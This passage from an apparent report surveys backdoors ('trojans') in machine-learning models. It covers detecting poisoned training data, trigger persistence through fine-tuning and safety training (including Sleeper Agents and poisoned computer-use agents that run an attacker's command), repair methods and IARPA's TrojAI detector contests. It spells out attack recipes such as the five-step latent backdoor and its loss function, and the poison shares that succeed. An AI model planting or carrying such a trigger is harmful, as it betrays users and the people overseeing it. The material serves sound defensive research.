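where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of q, and d is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The researchers used k = 16. A score well above 1 means that q is more isolated than its neighbours are. A refinement called DAO also raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fill near o.

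Huang and colleagues report ROC-AUC, the probability that a random poisoned picture scores higher than a random clean one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. They also removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. These are some of the results for DAO with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Trigger | Share poisoned | ROC-AUC | Clean pairs flagged to catch 95% of poison | ASR before | ASR after |
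|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.28% | 100% | 0% |
| Small patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 0.971 | 11.45% | 95% | 0% |
| Image filter | 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.27% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 0.1% | 0.988 | 4.30% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

For the plain patch, catching 95% of the roughly 230 poisoned pictures also meant flagging about 6,400 clean ones, a loss few developers would mind. When the poisoned pictures had correct captions, it meant flagging more than 260,000 clean ones. Even so, removing 10% of the data hardly affected the model's accuracy on clean pictures, which stayed at 16% to 17%. This is partly because the outliers include many useless images, such as notices that a picture is no longer available, which still carry the original picture's caption.

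Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, or one processor-hour. Training the CLIP model beforehand took about 100 processor-hours. LAION-5B is some 2,500 times as large, so if the scoring time grows in proportion, a hundred processors could score it in about a day. This is the strongest evidence against IARPA's description of cleaning as "impractical", at least for a developer who was going to train a large model anyway. But the study did not test the method on billions of pictures. On two other datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, the ROC-AUC for patches with correct captions was about 0.9. With a different image encoder, ViT-B-16, it was only 0.71, although that attack worked just 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the result.

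The older methods did not carry over well. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for examples with an unusually low loss, scored 0.28 on the plain patch, well below chance. In this kind of training, the loss on a pair is a noisy signal because it depends partly on which other pairs are in the batch.

An attacker who knows about the defence might try to make the poisoned pictures less isolated. The researchers simulated an attacker who could change the training procedure as well as the data to lower the outlier scores, and the detector still found the poison. They did not test an attacker who can change only the data but designs the pictures to evade this detector, which is the more likely case for a web dataset. Adding far more poison helps the attacker, because the poisoned pictures then become one another's neighbours. With 10% poison, DAO's ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, but it returned to almost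 1.0 when the researchers raised k to 256.

The detector also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with exactly the same caption in the original, unpoisoned dataset. The researchers used each of two models to reconstruct a cake-like pattern. When they pasted the pattern onto other pictures, the models matched those pictures to the cake caption 92% and 99% of the time. The researchers call this an unintentional backdoor, a trigger that a model learns without an attacker. The same search for a great white shark, run as a check, reached only 45% and 13%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark search started from random values.

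### Checking that a file has not changed

Several image datasets now include cryptographic hashes, which help keep poisoned pictures out of a downloaded copy. A picture's hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so a downloader can reject any replacement put up by the new owner of an expired domain.

Hashes do not protect against poison that was already in the data when the maintainers computed the hashes. LAION built LAION-5B from web data collected up to September 2022 but computed its hashes in early 2023, so a picture that someone replaced in between would have received a valid hash. Similarly, a hash of a Wikipedia snapshot can confirm that the snapshot hasn't changed, but it can't detect a malicious edit that the snapshot already contained.

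The check also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. In LAION-400M, it would reject the roughly 183 million changed pictures that Carlini and colleagues found, about 45% of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when a picture does, would keep more of the resized pictures, but it might also let through a picture to which an attacker has added only a small patch.

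Provenance records show where each example came from. They help if the user already has reason to distrust a source, but are harder to use to discover a bad one. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier defences, including one based on provenance, judged data by its effect on a model's accuracy, which a trojan barely changes on clean inputs.

### Filtering text for language models

Developers of language models already filter web text for quality, which removes crude poisoned examples. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an attack on pre-training data, a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise the texts, though, and expected that later versions could be harder to detect. The plain technical prose in Hu and colleagues' attack would probably also be harder for a quality classifier to detect.

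Some poisoned text may drop out before it reaches any filter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines content that outsiders add to websites. It introduces HalfLife, a method for measuring how much of this content remains after crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set, so protecting its snapshots would leave nearly all of the web text unprotected.

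Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, but filters have also struggled there. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, built around a topic, with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The researchers tried several anomaly detectors, set to flag 2% of the data, and a language model that judged each example for quality and safety. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1.0 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. It missed more than half of the poisoned examples, even though the researchers had matched the 2% cutoff to the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know.

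Loss is no more reliable for finding poisoned text than it was for finding poisoned captioned pictures. Some researchers have proposed removing the examples with the highest loss, because they expect a model to learn its ordinary task faster than the poison. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that the model learns the poison faster. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested removing high-loss examples against an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Removing half of the training data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had already taught the model to refuse some requests, so the poisoned refusals did not stand out.

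Methods from image classification can be adapted to text when the examples have labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for an attack success rate of 100%. General web text has no labels, so a defender would first have to find another way to group it.

### When the buyer has only the model

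An organisation that receives a finished model usually does not receive its training data. It therefore cannot check the hashes of the linked files, and it has no poisoned examples to cluster or score. Activation clustering on its own clean pictures would not help, because none of them contains the trigger. Even if the organisation learned that the training data was poisoned, it would have no cleaned dataset on which to retrain.

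Cleaning a public dataset does not repair models already trained on it. When LAION published the cleaned version of its dataset, Thiel praised the improvements but told ABC News, in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". An older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION data, remained easy to download until Runway ML removed it that week.

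The buyer can still test the model's behaviour, but ordinary tests rarely include the trigger. After later training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was removed from the test prompts. The buyer therefore has to look for the trojan in the model's weights, or in its responses to inputs chosen to activate it.

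## Does a trigger survive transfer learning and attempts to remove it?

Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes erases a trojan, but in most of the experiments described below the trigger still affected the new model. Most buyers therefore still need to check for trojans. Methods designed to remove trojans have worked well on small image classifiers but poorly on language models.

### Why clean data may leave a trojan in place

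Suppose a developer freezes the encoder f, so that its weights stay fixed, and trains only a new final part h. The new model is h(f(x)). Because f is unchanged, a picture with the trigger, A(x), produces exactly the same features f(A(x)) as before. If these features resemble those of one of the new classes, h will output that class, but if they resemble nothing in the new training data, its output is hard to predict.

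If the developer fine-tunes all the weights, the encoder changes too. Write L_clean for the loss on the developer's data and L_trojan for the loss on inputs with the trigger and the attacker's target label. Each training step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that lowers L_clean fastest. To a first approximation, this changes the trojan's loss by

ΔL_trojan ≈ −η (∇L_trojan · ∇L_clean)

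where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The trojan gets weaker only if the inner product is negative, which means that lowering one loss raises the other.

Fine-tuning on clean data often does not push the weights toward removing the trojan. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A ReLU neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on clean pictures, so its weights have no effect on L_clean and fine-tuning does not change them. The trojan can still fade, because the neuron depends on earlier layers and feeds into later ones, and training does change those. How quickly it fades has to be measured by experiment.

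### From American signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues ran the earliest test of whether a trigger survives transfer learning in their 2017 work on BadNets. They first trojaned a network that reads handwritten digits, using a bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 ways of making it mistake one digit for another. Its error on clean pictures never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of the pictures with the trigger got the wrong label. To test transfer learning, they then trojaned the American traffic-sign detector described earlier and used it to build a Swedish one.

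To adapt the trojaned American network to Swedish signs, they kept its convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they built a second Swedish network the same way from an American network without the trojan. They also tried to strengthen the trojan before the transfer by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger.

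| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Trojaned American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Trojaned, trigger neurons × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Trojaned, trigger neurons × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger neurons still fired in the Swedish network and made it less accurate, but the attacker could no longer choose which label it produced. This is probably because the new final layers started with random weights. Weights connected to a neuron that stays inactive during training hardly change, so when the trigger activates that neuron, it adds nearly random noise to the scores.

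The average drop of 25% in the paper's abstract comes from the version of the trojan strengthened 20 times. The ordinary trojan lowered accuracy by 13 points. Strengthening it also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which suggests that the neurons were not completely inactive without the trigger.

### Aiming at a class that does not exist yet

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way to keep control of the label. In their latent backdoor, the target class is missing from the published model and appears only when someone adapts it. For example, an attacker might publish a model that recognises celebrities, hoping that a company will adapt it to recognise its employees. The trigger should then make the company's system mistake anyone for one particular employee. The attack has five steps:

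1. Retrain a clean public model on pictures of the target and of other people, so that it temporarily includes the target class.
2. Choose a layer K, and compute a trigger pattern that makes the features of any picture at that layer as similar as possible to the target's.
3. Retrain the model to make them more similar still, while keeping it accurate.
4. Put the original final layer back, which removes the target class from the list of outputs.
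5. Publish the model with the advice to freeze at least the first K layers, as tutorials for honest models often recommend.

The loss in the third step is

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·D(F_K(A(x)), φ)

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, F_K(A(x)) is the output of layer K for a picture with the trigger, and φ is the typical output of that layer for pictures of the target. D measures the difference between these two outputs, and λ sets its weight. When the company later trains its new final layers on only clean data, including real pictures of the employee, those layers learn to map φ to the employee's name, which completes the trojan.

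The researchers tested this on four tasks. In the iris test, the published model recognised faces and was then adapted to recognise eyes. The attacker had 3 to 50 pictures of the target, or only one in a harder version.

| Later task | ASR, several pictures | ASR, one picture | Clean accuracy, trojaned source | Clean accuracy, honest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
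| American signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The clean accuracies are for the version with several pictures. The face recogniser's accuracy was 5.6 points lower than that of an untampered model, although Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. A developer who had also adapted an untampered model would probably have noticed the difference.

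The attack also worked with pictures from ordinary sources. The researchers photographed American stop signs with smartphones, used the photos to trojan a model for German signs, and reached an ASR of 100% after the transfer. They also considered an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president and so targets several politicians at once. The ASR was near 100% for up to three politicians and 60% for nine.

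This trojan works well only if the attacker computes the trigger and the developer leaves the right layers frozen. Random patterns used as triggers had an ASR below 20% in the traffic-sign test. In the face recogniser, the researchers planted the trojan at layer 14 of 16, and fine-tuning any earlier layer reduced the ASR to 0%. Those changes probably break the close match between two sets of features at layer 14 that the attack relies on.

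Training more layers is therefore a good defence against this attack, but it needs more data, and people use transfer learning because they don't have much. The face recogniser became less accurate as the researchers fine-tuned more of its layers on the same pictures.

### One encoder, many later tasks

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attacked encoders that developers use unchanged for many different tasks. The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and trains a trojaned version f′ to minimise

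L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ is small when pictures with the trigger get nearly the same features as a reference picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck. L₁ keeps the reference picture's features close to the features the clean encoder gives it, so that a later classifier will still classify it as a truck. L₂ does the same for ordinary pictures, which preserves accuracy. The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture, but not the later developer's data.

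The researchers trained encoders on two datasets of small images and built classifiers for three other datasets on top of each encoder. With a white square as the trigger, the attack success rate was 95.0% to 99.7% for the backdoored encoders. With a clean encoder, the classifiers assigned the target label to images containing the same square 1.7% to 46.1% of the time. The 46.1% came from a dataset of house numbers in which the target digit was the most common, and it included images that already showed that digit.

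Accuracy on images without the trigger usually stayed within one percentage point of the unattacked classifier's. On the house-number images it rose by 8 to 11 points, possibly because the attacker's extra training improved the features for these noisy pictures. The attack also worked on public encoders from Google and OpenAI.

The ASR varied greatly with the reference picture. In one test, three pictures of trucks gave ASRs of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The attack fails if the later classifier doesn't recognise the reference picture as a truck, because pictures with the trigger then get the same wrong label. An attacker can avoid this by using several reference pictures, and using all three trucks brought the ASR back above 99%. The later developer kept the encoder frozen in these tests, so the results don't show how well the trojan would survive if all the weights changed.

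### Planning for the victim's fine-tuning

Developers who adapt a language model often fine-tune all its weights. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed their trojan to survive this. Their training method, RIPPLe, penalises weights for which the inner product in the formula for ΔL_trojan is negative, because clean fine-tuning would start to undo a trojan at those weights. The attacker does not have the victim's data and may have to estimate the gradient on that data from similar data, such as film or restaurant reviews from another website.

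The researchers combined RIPPLe with "embedding surgery", which replaces the list of numbers that represents the trigger word inside the model. Doing the surgery before RIPPLe worked better than doing it afterwards, and better than combining surgery with ordinary data poisoning. They concluded that surgery gives RIPPLe a good starting point. In one experiment, they used company names as triggers for positive sentiment. A company could use such a trojan to make a review classifier favour it, and customers would activate the trojan by writing the company's name.

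All these experiments date from 2017 to 2021, used models that are tiny by present standards, and involved one round of adaptation to a fairly narrow task. A modern language model goes through several further rounds of training before anyone uses it as an assistant.

### From raw language model to assistant

A raw language model only predicts how a text continues. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. They then train it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one, for instance with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

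Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in the web data survives both stages. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, using the formats of five other models because the attacker did not know which format the developer would later use.

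| Target behaviour | Trigger needed? | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | yes | up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeat a private prompt | yes | above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Obey harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefer a chosen product or false fact | no | consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

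Zhang and colleagues count three of the four attacks as persistent, meaning that the effect was still measurable. One of the three, the attack on the model's beliefs, has no trigger, so it is not a trojan in the sense used here. The gibberish trojan was the strongest. It worked about as well with 0.01% of the data poisoned as with 0.1%, and still had a clear effect at 0.001%.

Safety training may have removed the trojan for harmful requests because its data included such requests with safe answers. Unlike most clean data, these examples train the model directly against the target behaviour, even though they don't contain the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. They had trained the models on only about 5% of the data normally used for this design. Even so, the trigger often made the models' answers incoherent.

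This result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training failed to remove trojans from language models. They planted the trojans after pre-training by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear how often a real attacker would have access at that stage. An attacker who can only publish web pages would not have it, but a dishonest supplier of finished models would, so *Sleeper Agents* is the more relevant experiment for a buyer who does not trust the supplier.

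Zhang and colleagues' gibberish trojan also lasted better than the one Souly and colleagues tested, which a small simulation of later training mostly removed. The amount of poison may be part of the reason. The smallest amount that worked for Zhang and colleagues was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or a million tokens, more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their poison as conversations, which is closer to how people use an assistant.

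### Agents trained to use a computer

The most recent of these experiments, from October 2026, adds reinforcement learning as a third stage. Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, in which the model practises computer tasks and gets a reward for solving them. The data in all three stages was clean. The figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison, and show the share of prompts on which it produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

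| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| String of ten rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The first stage, fine-tuning, made the trojan appear more often, and the last two stages had little effect on it. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the raw model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. An inspector who tested only the raw model could therefore badly underestimate how often the trojan would appear after a later developer fine-tuned the model.

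These percentages are higher than an ordinary ASR would be, because the model gets 32 attempts at each prompt. A model that produced the command in 8% of attempts on every prompt would also reach about 93%, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. For the rare characters, a chance of about one in 300 per attempt would be enough to produce their percentage. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success to run a program on the victim's computer.

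These figures are for poison written as plain prose. When the poison was written as imitation conversations, the final rate for the file path was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response but do not contradict something the model has learned as a fact. After fine-tuning, the trojan's success rate was 92.2% on file paths that had appeared in the poison and 92.0% on new ones, so the model had learned a general pattern.

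The final rate for the file path rose with model size, and was 51.9% for the middle model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but those are far larger than any they tested. Many developers now also train on selected high-quality data between pre-training and fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test the effect of this stage.

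### Cutting out the neurons

Since training on clean data tends to leave trigger neurons unchanged, a developer can try to find and remove them. In fine-pruning, one of the best-known methods, the developer runs clean inputs through the model, removes the neurons that are least active or useful on them, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data to restore any lost accuracy. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger. Fine-pruning should suit trojans that have their own groups of neurons, like the one in Gu and colleagues' sign detector.

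Pruning did not work on the latent backdoor. Yao and colleagues had to remove a quarter of the face recogniser's neurons before the ASR began to fall, and by the end of the test the recogniser's accuracy was below 11.5%. Pruning probably failed because the latent backdoor gives any face with the trigger the same features at one layer as the target's face. From that layer on, the trojan uses the neurons that the model needs to recognise the real person, which are active on clean data.

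Blurring every picture before it enters the model also reduced accuracy too much. When Yao and colleagues blurred the pictures enough to get the attack success rate (ASR) below 20%, accuracy fell below 65%.

The TrojAI program's teams tried other ways of changing the weights, including selective amnesia (SEAM). The developer retrains the model on clean data with random labels, which makes it forget both its ordinary task and the trojan, then restores the ordinary task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Because random labels deliberately disrupt the model's behaviour, they can damage a trojan that ordinary fine-tuning would leave intact.

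Another team's method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the other layers on a little clean data. The method relies on the team's finding that trojans disturb the symmetrical arrangement of classes that normally forms late in training. The clean data does not have to come from the original training set, which helps a buyer who never received that set.

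The developer can also use distillation, which fine-tunes a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" on clean inputs. One such method trains the student to copy the teacher's attention, meaning the parts of a picture that matter most inside the network. Its inventors reported neutralising trojans with 5% of the clean training data.

### Scoring a repair

Anyone can remove a trojan by destroying the model, so a useful score has to measure both what the repair removes and what it keeps. TrojAI's score, called fidelity, is

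fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair lowers the ASR from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%. It removes 76/95, or 0.80, of the ASR and keeps 81/90, or 0.90, of the clean accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A perfect repair scores 1, and returning the trojaned model unchanged scores 0.

The tests also include clean models, because a buyer doesn't know which models need repair. For clean models, TrojAI sets the first factor to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps. For language models, TrojAI replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

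### Good results on road signs

TrojAI's final report compares three methods on image classifiers:

| Method | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

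The report gives the best method's fidelity as 0.94 in its text and 0.97 in its table. The table's other columns fit 0.94 better. If half the models were clean, and both accuracy and ASR were close to 100% before the repair, the average fidelity would be (0.93 × 0.96 + 0.98)/2, or about 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the other two methods' scores to within about 0.01.

The winning method, from a team at the research institute SRI, uses a second network that compares the activations a new picture produces in the suspect model with those for 300 clean reference pictures. The second network then outputs corrected activations, which the suspect model uses to compute its answer. The team trained the second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned with patches, using up to 20 clean and 20 poisoned pictures per classifier.

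This is a strong result, but the correction happens each time the model runs, and the trojan stays in the weights. Someone who copied the weights to build another model would get the trojan without the protection. The second network also learned from known trojans of a similar kind, so its score does not measure how well it would handle an image filter or a latent backdoor. In a separate test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the remaining ASR from 18% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy from 97% to about 90%.

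### Weak results on language models

For language models, the best entry on the TrojAI leaderboard shown in the final report had a fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for example code supplied by NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests. The best image result was much higher, and the real difference is even larger because much of the language-model score comes from clean models.

The leaderboard's average MMLU scores for trojaned models, clean models and all models imply that about 43% of the models were clean. A program that did nothing would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on the rest, for an average fidelity of about 0.43. The best entry scored only 0.09 higher. After the best entry's repairs, the trigger still worked 66% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the example code.

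The entry that lowered the ASR most, to about 41%, also cut the MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Its fidelity was 0.30. No entry in this round removed most of the trojan's effect while keeping the model useful.

Repairs with the same fidelity score can fail in very different ways. Pruning the image classifiers and the best language-model entry both scored 0.52. Pruning removed most of the trojan's effect but ruined many clean models, while the language-model entry kept the models useful but left most of the trojan's effect in place. A buyer choosing between two repairs needs to know how much of the trojan's effect each one removes and how useful the models remain, with separate figures for clean and trojaned models.

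SRI also developed a repair for language models that does change the weights. Its method, Tele-LoRA, uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can merge into a model. Tele-LoRA runs harmless sentences through the suspect model and predicts the adapter's weights from the resulting activations, instead of training the adapter on examples as developers normally do. A small network with about 30,000 parameters, trained on models with known trojans, makes the prediction.

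This repair method avoids the memory needed to fine-tune a large model, and the repaired model takes the same compute to run as the original. The method still needs trojaned models to learn from, and a real attacker may use a kind of trojan that none of them contains.

### Blocking the action instead

A developer can also try to stop an agent's target behaviour without removing the trojan. Hu and colleagues recommend this because their agent has to run a particular kind of command for the attack to succeed, whatever the trigger is. The developer can run the agent in a sandbox with few permissions, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. A classifier can also check each command before it runs.

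Such checks suit a trojan that downloads and runs a program, since the command itself is suspicious. They would be less effective against a trojaned coding agent that adds a subtle flaw to the software it writes, because its owner wants it to write code. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned web data can train an agent to adapt such a flaw to each piece of software.

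## How did the TrojAI program test trojan detectors?

A buyer who cannot rely on removing a trojan needs to know whether a model contains one. IARPA created TrojAI to develop software that could detect a trojan from the finished model, and to measure how often that software was right. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that this required reference collections of clean and trojaned models, and a contest that tested detectors on models their inventors had never seen.

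IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and is separate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IARPA announced TrojAI to possible contractors in February 2019, called for proposals that May and started the work in 2020. In 2022 it expanded the program to cover more kinds of models and repairing trojaned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* listed Jeffrey Alstott as program manager in 2020, and Reese held the post when the final report came out in January 2026.

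IARPA lists four main contractors that built detectors: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the defence contractor Peraton, and SRI. Researchers from several universities worked on their teams. Four other institutions did the testing: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST also published datasets and ran an open leaderboard that outside researchers could enter.

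### What the buyer has to work with

In TrojAI's scenario, a buyer has paid someone else to train a model, cannot see how it was trained, and must decide whether to trust it. IARPA chose this scenario because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories.

In the first four rounds, each detector received the model file and a few clean example pictures for each class, according to NIST's *Submission*. By Round 10, in 2022, it also received labelled models from that round's training set and the clean dataset to which the testers had added their triggers. A buyer who couldn't see how the model was trained would probably have neither, so success in that round is weaker evidence about what such a buyer could do.

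### One round from start to finish

In Round 1, held in the summer of 2020, the testers trained 1,200 image classifiers. They made each training picture by pasting a traffic sign onto a street scene. For the trojaned models, they also added a coloured polygon to some pictures and changed their labels. They published 1,000 of the models and identified the trojaned ones so that teams could develop detectors. They withheld 100 models as a test set and another 100 as a holdout set.

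Over the program, the testers trained 28,235 models that they did not use in any round, some because they were not accurate enough and others because the testers had made too many. Most trojans also had to work well. In a 2024 round with language models, for example, every trigger needed an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%.

To enter, a team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and shared the file with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container into a virtual machine with no network connection, ten processor cores and one graphics processor, then ran the detector on one hidden model at a time. For each model, the detector had to return the probability that the model contained a trojan. If the detector crashed or ran out of time, NIST recorded 0.5 for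 the missing answers. NIST posted the average score on the leaderboard.

The testers did not send the hidden models to the teams, although that would have been much simpler. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers could then have examined the models by hand, while the program wanted software that works without its inventors. NIST also suppressed the detectors' logs during the official test because a team could have used them to copy out information about the hidden models.

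Teams could submit again after roughly 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the test set without seeing it by making small changes and keeping those that raised the score. The testers therefore used the holdout set to check whether a good result still held on models that had not been used for this tuning.

### The cost of being confidently wrong

At first, the main score was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability p, its cost is

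- −ln(p) if the model is trojaned
- −ln(1 − p) if the model is clean

and the final score is the average cost over all the models. Lower is better. For a clean model, this gives:

| Probability of a trojan | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

A buyer would probably reject the clean model whether the detector gave it a 0.9 or a 0.999 probability of being trojaned, but the scoring penalty is three times as large at 0.999. At a probability of exactly 1, the penalty would be infinite.

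Teams soon learned to clip their detectors' outputs, which means replacing any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. Suppose a detector outputs a probability of either 0.001 or 0.999 for each of 100 models and misclassifies five. Its cross-entropy is (95 × 0.001 + 5 × 6.91)/100, or about 0.346. Clipping the probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95 lowers the cross-entropy to (95 × 0.051 + 5 × 3.00)/100, or about 0.199, without changing how the detector classifies any model.

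The pass mark for Round 1 was 0.3465, half the score of a detector that always answers 0.5. The detector in the example would therefore only just have passed without clipping, despite being right 95% of the time. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the holdout results for the five containers that had passed on the test set:

| Team | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first container | 0.225 | 0.971 |
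| IceTorch, second container | 0.233 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.895 |

NIST took this as a sign that the teams as a group had not fitted their detectors too closely to the test set. Two of the four teams missed the pass mark on the holdout set, but that set had only 100 models, and the confidence intervals for both teams' scores included the pass mark.

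### Why the program moved to ROC-AUC

Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities when they could have been improving their detectors. TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure for detection, though the leaderboard continued to show cross-entropy. (The rounds on repair used the fidelity score instead.)

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models 0.40 and 0.30, and two clean ones 0.35 and 0.10. The trojaned model has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Halving all four scores, or clipping them without creating ties, would not change the ROC-AUC.

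ROC-AUC suits a program that wants to know whether a detector has found a useful signal, but it is less helpful to a buyer with one model and one score, because it does not supply a cutoff for rejecting models. In the example, a buyer who rejected only models with scores above 0.5 would accept both trojaned ones. Cross-entropy at least rewarded detectors whose probabilities a buyer could use without adjustment.

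The leaderboard later showed other measures too. For Round 3, Kulp-McDowall announced that it would include confidence intervals, running time and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1.

### From road signs to language models

Over the whole program, the testers built 19,264 models for 27 datasets, and about half of the models contained trojans. Reese and colleagues list the datasets one by one, and their figures add up as follows:

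| Kind of model | Examples of tasks | Models | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models for one task | judging sentiment, finding names, answering questions | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Image classifiers | recognising traffic signs | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Cybersecurity models | recognising malware and botnet traffic | 2,568 | 44 |
| Game-playing and navigating agents | crossing a grid, steering a simulated vehicle | 1,912 | 61 |
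| Object detectors | finding and labelling objects in a picture | 918 | 208 |
| Large language models | general text | 194 | 815 |

Language models make up 1% of the models in the collection but take up a quarter of its storage. The language models in one 2024 round averaged nearly 13 gigabytes each, while the models that classified PDF files averaged about 0.2 megabytes. The largest language models had 9 billion parameters.

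The triggers had to suit each task. The PDF classifiers took as input 135 numbers describing each file, such as how many pages and pieces of JavaScript it had, rather than the file itself. The testers took harmless files, changed between 3 and 30 of the numbers that most influenced a clean model, and kept the correct label, "harmless". Training on these files taught the model to treat the changed values as a sign of a safe file, so an attacker could give malware the same values to make it look safe. The testers used only changes that could correspond to a valid PDF.

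For the agents, the testers poisoned the reward instead of a label. In one game, the agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava. In the randomised version, the trigger was a cross made of five lava squares. Whenever the agent saw this cross during training, the reward changed for the rest of the game so that the agent earned points for walking into one of those five squares. Because the cross could also occur by chance, though it rarely did, an attacker could use it by arranging the surroundings, without tampering with the signal between the agent's sensors and its network.

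In a three-dimensional simulation, the trigger was other objects flanking or following the agent in a set formation. When this happened, the agent drove towards an obstacle it would normally avoid.

### Fewer models to learn from

TrojAI gave the teams fewer labelled models as it went on. The March 2021 round on sentiment had 1,656 training models and 504 test models. The next round on the same task, a month later, had 48 training models and 480 test models. A 2024 round with language models had 12 training models and 12 test models.

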